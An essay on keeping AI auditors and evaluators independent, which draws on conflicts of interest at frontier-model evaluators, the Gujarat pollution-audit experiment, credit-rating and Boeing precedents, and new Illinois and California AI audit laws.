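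Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software that Boeing had added to the plane pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

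Commercial pressure and the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information reinforced each other. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff to find and report problems, while Boeing wanted to finish the plane quickly and avoid expensive pilot training. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and barred manufacturers' supervisors from interfering with their work.

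### What AI reviewers stand to lose

An AI reviewer may depend on a company for access to its models, even if not for money. Brundage and colleagues point out that reviewers need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to soften a finding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how outside researchers who probe AI systems also risk losing access. *V* in the model then includes the value of future access, so an unpaid reviewer can have as much to lose as a paid one.

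METR is a good example because it has removed most of the financial pressure. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses "significant free tokens". It has many donors, including charitable foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it could probably afford to lose the tokens, but it couldn't buy access to a company's internal records.

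Other reviewers have closer financial ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate but refuses any payment that depends on the result.

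These documented conflicts of interest aren't evidence that anyone changed a finding. Apollo's rule prevents a company from buying a particular verdict, but Apollo could still hope for another contract. If employees of the two companies stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace more than a third of its income, though separate individuals are less likely to act together than a company's management.

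### Evaluators with other business

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but would fund the work directly.

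Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms had also been selling AI services together since December 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reported that the partnership included training for around 30,000 people. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its own terms for such work. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture seems plainly to fail that condition. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also stated that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially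 or operationally.

Accenture's size doesn't guarantee that it will be strict with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would amount to about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, but Enron also provided less than 1% of Andersen's. The contract's share of revenue matters more for the people doing the work. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluations and may depend on the contract much more than the parent company does.

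A consultancy has a stronger conflict when it assesses controls it helped to design, because a bad report would criticise its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the hypothetical example of an AI developer hiring the same firm for both jobs. Desai runs an assurance firm that could gain from stricter rules, but Andersen's advice on Enron's partnerships shows the concern is realistic. Anthropic's announcement describes Accenture's job as testing safeguards, not designing them, so there is no reason to suspect this conflict there.

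### Staff, funders and a shared outlook

Frontier companies want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models. METR's founder, writing online as ElizabethBarnes, says that METR competes directly with the companies for staff. An evaluator may think about a future job at the company while writing a report, and one who used to work there may still have friends there or own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in frontier companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors.

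*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the evaluators who belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. From these public facts about careers and donations, Bak-Coleman concludes that evaluators may have manufactured only an appearance of independence, which is an opinion about how far a reasonable person should trust them.

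The Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, includes an employment check. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary while the evaluation is still under way. This gap is serious because a job offer can influence someone as much as a fee.

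The suspicion that shared beliefs make evaluators lenient is harder to assess. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Such ties don't show that an evaluator is lenient, and someone who believes that AI might destroy humanity may well be harsher on an AI company than other reviewers.

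The more likely effect is on what evaluators choose to examine. If the same donors pay for most of the field and care mainly about catastrophes, evaluators may neglect faulty hiring software or bad medical advice. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that verifiers could be captured by industry or by an ideology, and want them to cover everyday harms as well. They work for organisations in the same field, so they also have an interest in how it develops.

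### Who controls the report

A company that can control what the public reads doesn't need to influence the evaluator's opinion. Kalkar and colleagues say that frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a similar complaint about assessors that the companies select.

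In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment relied on, but METR couldn't publish the answers. The arrangement for its 2026 pilot with four companies was better in one respect. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

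Even when a report's conclusions are honest, a company can distort it by approving only the evidence that supports a favourable conclusion. Readers will then think the case is stronger than the evaluator does. A list of the missing evidence, like the one in METR's November assessment, reduces this problem.

### How an accurate certificate can mislead

Suppose a certifier tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon, and correctly reports that it won't. The company then advertises the product as "independently certified", and a school buys it for children. The certificate is accurate, but the school can't learn from it whether the chatbot encourages self-harm. HireVue's announcement about its narrow audit had a similar problem.

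Readers can also mistake a limited review for continuing supervision. Responding to confusion about whether it was an auditor, METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it hadn't intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A certifier can't stop people from exaggerating its role, but it can correct them publicly, as METR did.

A certificate can also protect a company from the people it harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". FDA approval protected a medical device maker in this way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where a patient sued over a catheter that had burst during surgery. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claims because the FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure. The court had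 earlier refused to give the same general protection to devices that had passed only the less demanding 510(k) review.

Such protection may be reasonable after a thorough review, because a company that has done everything the regulator asked needs some certainty. It makes much less sense for a narrow AI certificate. If a lender passes a test for equal approval rates, a court shouldn't treat that as a defence against a claim that it wrongly rejects more women than men who would have repaid.

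Attaching legal benefits to a certificate can also make the certifier less careful. Before 2008, financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a high rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. A certificate that brings automatic legal protection would likewise be worth buying even if people doubted it.

### Can reputation keep certifiers honest?

The best argument for trusting paid certifiers is that companies won't pay for a certificate nobody believes. A certifier with many clients could lose all of them by lying for one, as Andersen did, and an injured customer might sue it. A good company may want a strict certifier, because its certificate is worth more if bad companies can't get one.

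*Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) examined about 2,000 changes in corporate credit ratings and found that the agencies' behaviour fitted a desire to protect their reputations better than a desire to please the companies that paid them. This is compatible with the higher grades after Standard & Poor's changed who paid, because reputation can limit leniency without eliminating it.

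Reputation seems to work best at keeping certifiers honest when failures appear quickly, outsiders can trace them to a particular certifier, and the people who rely on the certificate care whether it is accurate. Corporate bond ratings come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since companies regularly default and investors can compare the defaults with the ratings. Mortgage securities were much worse at revealing failures quickly, because the failures came together after years in which rating them had been profitable. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors of factory pollution reported more truthfully after a change in how they were chosen and paid, which would be surprising if reputation had already been enough to keep them honest.

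Competition among certifiers doesn't necessarily help. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that the older agencies' ratings became higher and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. A client with more alternatives can more easily leave a strict certifier, so *q* rises.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern for reputation keeps AI certifiers strict. Biased hiring software can escape notice for years, so reputation is a weak safeguard for certifiers of those products. Frontier companies attract much more scrutiny, but there are few of them, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting any one. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

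METR's dealings with Anthropic are somewhat reassuring. In May 2026 METR published criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, and in October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Five days later, METR published its critical review of the company's misalignment report. METR evidently didn't lose its access for being honest. But this is one prominent reviewer and one company under intense public attention, and the public rarely hears about reviewers whom a company chose not to invite back.

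Replacing private certifiers with government inspectors wouldn't remove the problem. A government inspector doesn't depend on the company for fees, but may want a job there later or may answer to a minister who wants the product on sale. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. International bodies can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts on its AI panel, some of whose members had links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

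## What rules could keep certifiers independent and competent?

Certifiers are more honest when the companies they check don't choose or pay them and when somebody rechecks their work. The best direct evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a package of such rules and found that false reports fell by about 80%.

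### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The system already had some reasonable safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

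The safeguards didn't work. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants just below it. When independent teams measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the samples.

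The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly picked 233 for a new system, which lasted two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't pick another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
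3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit from about 29% to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms.

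Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, gives this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of mostly saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

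Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the plants got them as a package. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably fail on their own. A central pool wouldn't stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one, and a better-paid auditor could take the extra money and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated the readings. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system relative to those under the old rules, which suggests that the bonus helped. But in the second year no plants had the other changes without the bonus, so the researchers couldn't rule out another cause.

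Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random so that officials can't influence the choice. India followed in August 2025 with national rules that also use random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. Duflo and colleagues' reasoning supports this, because an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

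### What could AI schemes copy?

For audits of hiring software, New York City could charge each employer a fixed fee, choose an auditor at random from an approved list, and have a second team recalculate one in five impact ratios from the original records. The second team would quickly notice if an auditor had used random numbers instead of applicants' real scores.

A fixed fee would also help good auditors stay in business. In Gujarat, careful auditors had to compete with firms that charged less than the measurements cost. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that in AI, too, rules protect auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them.

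Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because an evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, while a pollution auditor can learn what to measure in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a random draw might include only three or four. Drawing at random would still be worth doing because it would prevent the company from picking the most lenient of them.

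Repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses require a right answer to compare with. Two honest teams should get similar numbers from the same chimney but could disagree about whether a model is deceptive. An overseer could instead plant a fault in a test model, as *AuditBench* did, and see whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on the same idea, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports it. This would test competence more than honesty, and an evaluator might learn to spot planted faults but still miss natural ones.

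Accurate audits reduced pollution because Gujarat's regulator punished heavy polluters. New York's hiring law has no pass mark, so an honest audit might not change what an employer does. Better rules for auditors also don't stop companies from avoiding audits. Under both the old and new systems, roughly 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment failed to submit an audit in any given year.

### Choosing and paying the certifier

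In the simple model of a certifier's incentives, a certifier that reports honestly risks losing the client. If a third party assigns the certifier, the client can't drop it for being honest. The main drawback is a worse match, since a random draw might send a specialist in CV screening to examine a medical chatbot. The third party can reduce this problem by drawing only from certifiers with the right expertise, but it then needs enough expertise to judge theirs. Whoever runs the assignment also becomes a target for lobbying, which is a good reason to make the final choice at random.

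With pooled funding, companies don't pay their certifiers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund with clear eligibility requirements, such as a record of finding flaws in AI systems and strong internal security. It cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it. Outside management also makes it less likely that competitors who pool money will break antitrust law.

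A pool adds administrative costs, and careful companies may subsidise audits of careless ones. Worse, if three companies supply most of the money for a voluntary pool and can stop whenever they like, they have much the same influence over the fund that a client has over its auditor. A compulsory fee would fix this but would require a law.

### Limiting ties between certifier and company

A ban on consulting for the same client stops certifiers from judging their own advice and from going easy on a company to win more profitable work. India's new rules bar auditors from any project on which they or their firm previously consulted, and from projects in which they have family or financial ties. Such bans exclude some of the people who know a system best. In a field as small as frontier evaluation, a lifetime ban might leave nobody to do the certifying, so a limit of a few years would be more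 practical. The ban should cover the whole corporate group, or a consultancy could put its evaluators in a subsidiary.

Rotation is meant to prevent certifiers from becoming too close to a client. It is weak by itself, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows, because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business and had the same reason to be lenient. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Rotation is also expensive for complicated systems, since each new certifier has to learn them from scratch. A fixed term of perhaps five years, without dismissal or renewal, seems better than frequent changes, because the certifier would have time to learn the system and nothing to gain from pleasing the company.

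Disclosure of ties is the easiest safeguard to adopt and one of the weakest. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins and to explain how they manage conflicts. This lets a customer reject an obviously compromised report. But a reader who learns that an evaluator gets a tenth of its income from the company still doesn't know how much to discount the findings. Disclosure works best when a rule attaches consequences to it, such as automatic disqualification of evaluators who get more than a certain share of their income from the company.

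### Catching bad audits

Repeat audits by a second team catch both dishonesty and incompetence. If a regulator repeats one in five audits at random, it has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten falsified audits, but only a 20% chance if just one was falsified. Random checks therefore suit certifiers with many clients. For a frontier evaluator with two or three clients, the second team should repeat some part of every audit. If a repeat costs as much as the original, checking one audit in five adds 20% to the total bill. It also gives more people access to the company's secrets.

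A second team can also be useful when both teams are honest. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, which has more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Public disagreement is better than false certainty, although it may confuse customers who wanted a simple pass or fail.

Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful and honest. An injured customer could sue a certifier that had been negligent, and a regulator could fine one that had lied. But certifiers may respond by charging more, avoiding risky clients or writing reports so narrow that nobody can blame them. Large awards also won't deter a firm too small to pay them, unless the law requires it to carry insurance. A sensible law would punish certifiers for skipping tests or hiding results, but not for honest mistakes about questions nobody knows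 how to answer. NTIA adds that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability and protecting others, perhaps researchers, from it.

Whistleblower channels help only when someone inside knows that a report is false. A junior evaluator might see a manager delete a finding, or a company engineer might know that the auditors tested the wrong model. Both need protection against dismissal and a way to tell the regulator or accreditor without breaking their confidentiality agreements. The channel has to be secure because complaints may contain trade secrets. Its staff will also spend some time on complaints that turn out to be wrong.

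Publishing the scope of an audit prevents a company from presenting a narrow test as general approval, and publishing adverse findings prevents it from hiding a failure. For this to work, the certifier should register each audit before it begins. Otherwise the company can cancel an audit that is going badly, and nobody will know that it took place. Publication can expose secrets or security flaws, so certifiers will have to delay or withhold some details. It also makes voluntary audits less attractive, because a company can avoid the risk of a published bad result by not commissioning an audit.

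If a government could adopt only three of these safeguards, it should probably choose assignment, pooled payment and repeat audits. They come closest to the Gujarat package and are the hardest for a company to get around.

### Who oversees the certifiers?

Somebody has to decide who may certify AI systems and remove certifiers who do it badly. The existing system is accreditation under international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, named responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that a certifier meets these requirements by reviewing its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also assess one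 another.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how its models behave. A lender could have excellent policies and still use software that turns away too many creditworthy women. The accreditation system is also close to the industry it oversees. The IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined an AI consortium that UKAS formed with the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies. These organisations know a great deal about certification, but they also benefit when its use grows.

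A public board would be more independent. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* calls the wider system of financial standards and oversight relatively effective, though not without critics, and reports suggestions for similar boards to oversee AI auditors. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB tries to catch the effects of this conflict of interest without removing it.

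In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed addressing both problems with a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect industry fees to support them, and assign them to audits.

| | ISO accreditation | A board like the PCAOB | The proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The clearinghouse |
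| Who pays the auditor? | The company | The company | A fund, from industry fees |
| Who checks the auditor? | A national accreditation body | The board, under the SEC | The clearinghouse, with direct government oversight |
| Main advantage | It already exists in many countries | It can inspect individual audits and punish firms | It separates auditors from their clients |
| Main weakness | The standard doesn't test models | The conflict of interest remains | Companies would have to opt in |

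The clearinghouse is the best of the three in theory because it copies two of the most important parts of the Gujarat reform. Its main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join unless customers or governments refuse to deal with those that stay out. A compulsory version with the PCAOB's power to inspect individual audits would be considerably stronger.

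Keeping oversight politically independent is also difficult. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants Congress to secure a role for those agencies in overseeing private auditors. The same decisions could expose a federal clearinghouse to political pressure. The problem with an industry body is its dependence on the companies it oversees. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models with input from the industry. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers and is funded by them.

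No arrangement has a final overseer that everyone can trust without checking. To let outsiders judge its work, an overseer can publish how many audits it repeated, how often the repeat audits disagreed with the originals, and what happened to the certifiers in those cases. It also needs to be able to conduct audits itself. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* recommends that the federal government build the capacity to conduct its own evaluations and act as a backstop.

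### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private organisations a larger role. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what result it wants, and private regulators compete to achieve it. For medical chatbots, the system might work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that no more than one answer in 100,000 may contain dangerous advice.
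2. It licenses several private regulators and requires every chatbot company to hire one.
3. Each regulator decides how its clients will meet the target. One might test every new version, while another monitors real conversations.
4. Companies choose among the regulators, which gives each regulator a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive methods.
5. The government measures the results. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the regulator can lose its licence.

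This model is attractive because officials wouldn't have to write detailed technical rules that go out of date within months, and private regulators could pay enough to hire specialists. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version, in which companies that opt in to verification get a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom campaigns for this model, and Clark's company would be regulated under it, so both have an interest in how the idea develops.

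Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark would address this by having the government regulate the private regulators. A lenient regulator might attract clients for a while, but those clients' bad results would cost it its licence and all its business. Companies would then look for an efficient regulator instead of a weak one.

This answer works only if the government measures the results. The old system in Gujarat also had licensed auditors who competed for clients and could lose their licences, but nobody repeated their measurements, and competition drove prices below the cost of doing the work. For medical chatbots, the government could test a large sample of answers from each regulator's clients and compare them with the target.

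Judging regulators by their clients' records works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose two regulators have five clients each. The strict one keeps each client's chance of causing a disaster at 0.1% a year, while the lenient one lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 60% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them until a disaster happened. It would have to judge them by something more frequent, such as how often its own testers got past their clients' safeguards, and hope that this predicted disasters.

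The government could also make it harder for companies to shop around for a regulator. It could forbid them to change regulators during an investigation, make them publish their reasons for changing, or assign regulators at random. Random assignment would stop the shopping entirely but also remove the competition that is supposed to make regulatory markets efficient. Letting companies choose, with frequent government testing, may be a reasonable compromise for hiring tools and chatbots, but random assignment looks safer for frontier models.

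### Are there enough auditors?

Governments are asking for more audits than the profession can easily supply. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six large AI companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, a Chicago Tribune column from July 2026, complained that the state's new law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

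Some organisations already assess AI systems, but there are too few qualified people to do this work. In 2024, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply of people ready to do the job. It recommended investing more in training students in subjects such as applied statistics. That training will take years to ease the shortage, and the best graduates can also work for the AI companies.

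A full audit also requires skills that few people combine. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Mixed teams are the quickest solution, but each group must understand the other's work well enough to notice mistakes.

Independence rules worsen the shortage of experts in the short run, because they exclude the many who own shares in frontier companies. A scheme could let those experts advise on technical questions while someone without ties to the companies makes the final decision. It could also audit the most important systems first, because requiring thousands of audits at once would produce mostly bad ones.

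Companies that use AI told Fathom they needed independent assurance, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that they had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. When buyers can't recognise good work, cheap audits tend to win business, as they did in Gujarat.

### What does an AIUC-1 certificate attest?

Accountants and insurers are already selling new certificates to meet this demand. In 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents, and certification includes technical testing of the agent, with new tests every quarter. Assurance firms carry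 out the assessments for paying clients. Desai, who calls the offering a promising step, runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

The combined product attests that the company's controls satisfied the accountant and that its agent met AIUC's standard when the auditors tested it. This is useful to a business that wants to know whether a customer-service agent will leak its data. It doesn't show that the underlying model lacks dangerous abilities, or that the agent treats men and women equally, unless the tests covered them. Quarterly testing is much better than a single test, but a company can change its agent many times between tests.

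AIUC's insurance business gives it an unusual reason to be strict, because it loses money when an agent it has both certified and insured causes an expensive accident. That incentive doesn't extend to harms that never lead to a claim, such as an agent giving worse service to people with foreign names.

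## What do current laws and agreements require?

No US law in force in December 2026 requires frontier AI companies to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year starting in 2028. California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, and six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily. The European Union already requires yearly audits of large online platforms, but it will let the makers of most high-risk AI, including hiring and lending software, assess themselves.

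### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The strictest of the American laws is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

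The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act would not cover a model that rejected every job applicant from one ethnic group.

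The auditor mostly checks and reports on whether a company has substantially complied with its own "frontier AI framework", which the company must publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights and how it responds to incidents. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, but it does add some duties that are the same for every company, such as publishing a report with each new model, sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and making no materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

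A company has a legal reason to promise little in its framework. If it promises not to release a model until its bioweapon safeguards have passed a specified test, it breaks the framework by releasing a model that failed. The same release may comply with a framework that promises only that senior staff will consider the test results. Publication limits this incentive somewhat, because outsiders can criticise a weak framework and the company must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so the audits could become more demanding as those standards develop.

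This kind of audit can still reveal important failures. If a company had promised in its framework to filter bioweapon requests, an auditor could report a lapse like Anthropic's as a clear breach.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor work on its premises and impose confidentiality requirements. These are reasonable protections. But the Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test the models, and an auditor shouldn't have to argue about whether a model counts as "materials". The Act also doesn't limit what the confidentiality requirements may forbid. Its whistleblower protections cover only the company's own safety staff, so an auditor's employee who wanted to warn the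 state would have to look to other laws for protection.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and its report must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The Act also doesn't require accreditation or rotation, or expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to the same client.

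Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in their version too. Guidehouse had better terms when it reviewed Meta because it could give the government confidential information.

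A bad report may give the attorney general evidence of an offence, but it isn't an offence in itself. A company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least about that much, so a company that cared only about money would save little or nothing by having a thorough first audit instead of paying the fine. Bad publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does.

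### California: designation and registration

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires auditors who do certain kinds of work to register. Neither bill requires developers to be audited. A separate California law already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and Illinois will have a similar requirement.

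The final text of the IVO law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for IVO designation, what qualifies them and what would make them lose it. An applicant must describe its expertise and propose the tests and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from that company, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that account for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity.

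This resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but companies don't have to hire an IVO, and the state doesn't set outcomes that an IVO's clients must achieve. An earlier version of the bill would have had a new commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the agency instead considers existing standards and consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

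Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its governance and any funding changes that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how many clients it assessed or how many did badly, though those figures would have been more useful for spotting a lenient IVO.

The legal benefit of an assessment also shrank. Under an early draft listed in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. A patient suing over a chatbot's dangerous advice about a drug would have had to produce evidence to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit, but the patient can respond that it didn't cover medical advice or that it warned of this problem.

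The final version is fairer to injured people but gives companies less reason to volunteer. Few may join the scheme unless their customers or insurers start asking for an IVO's assessment.

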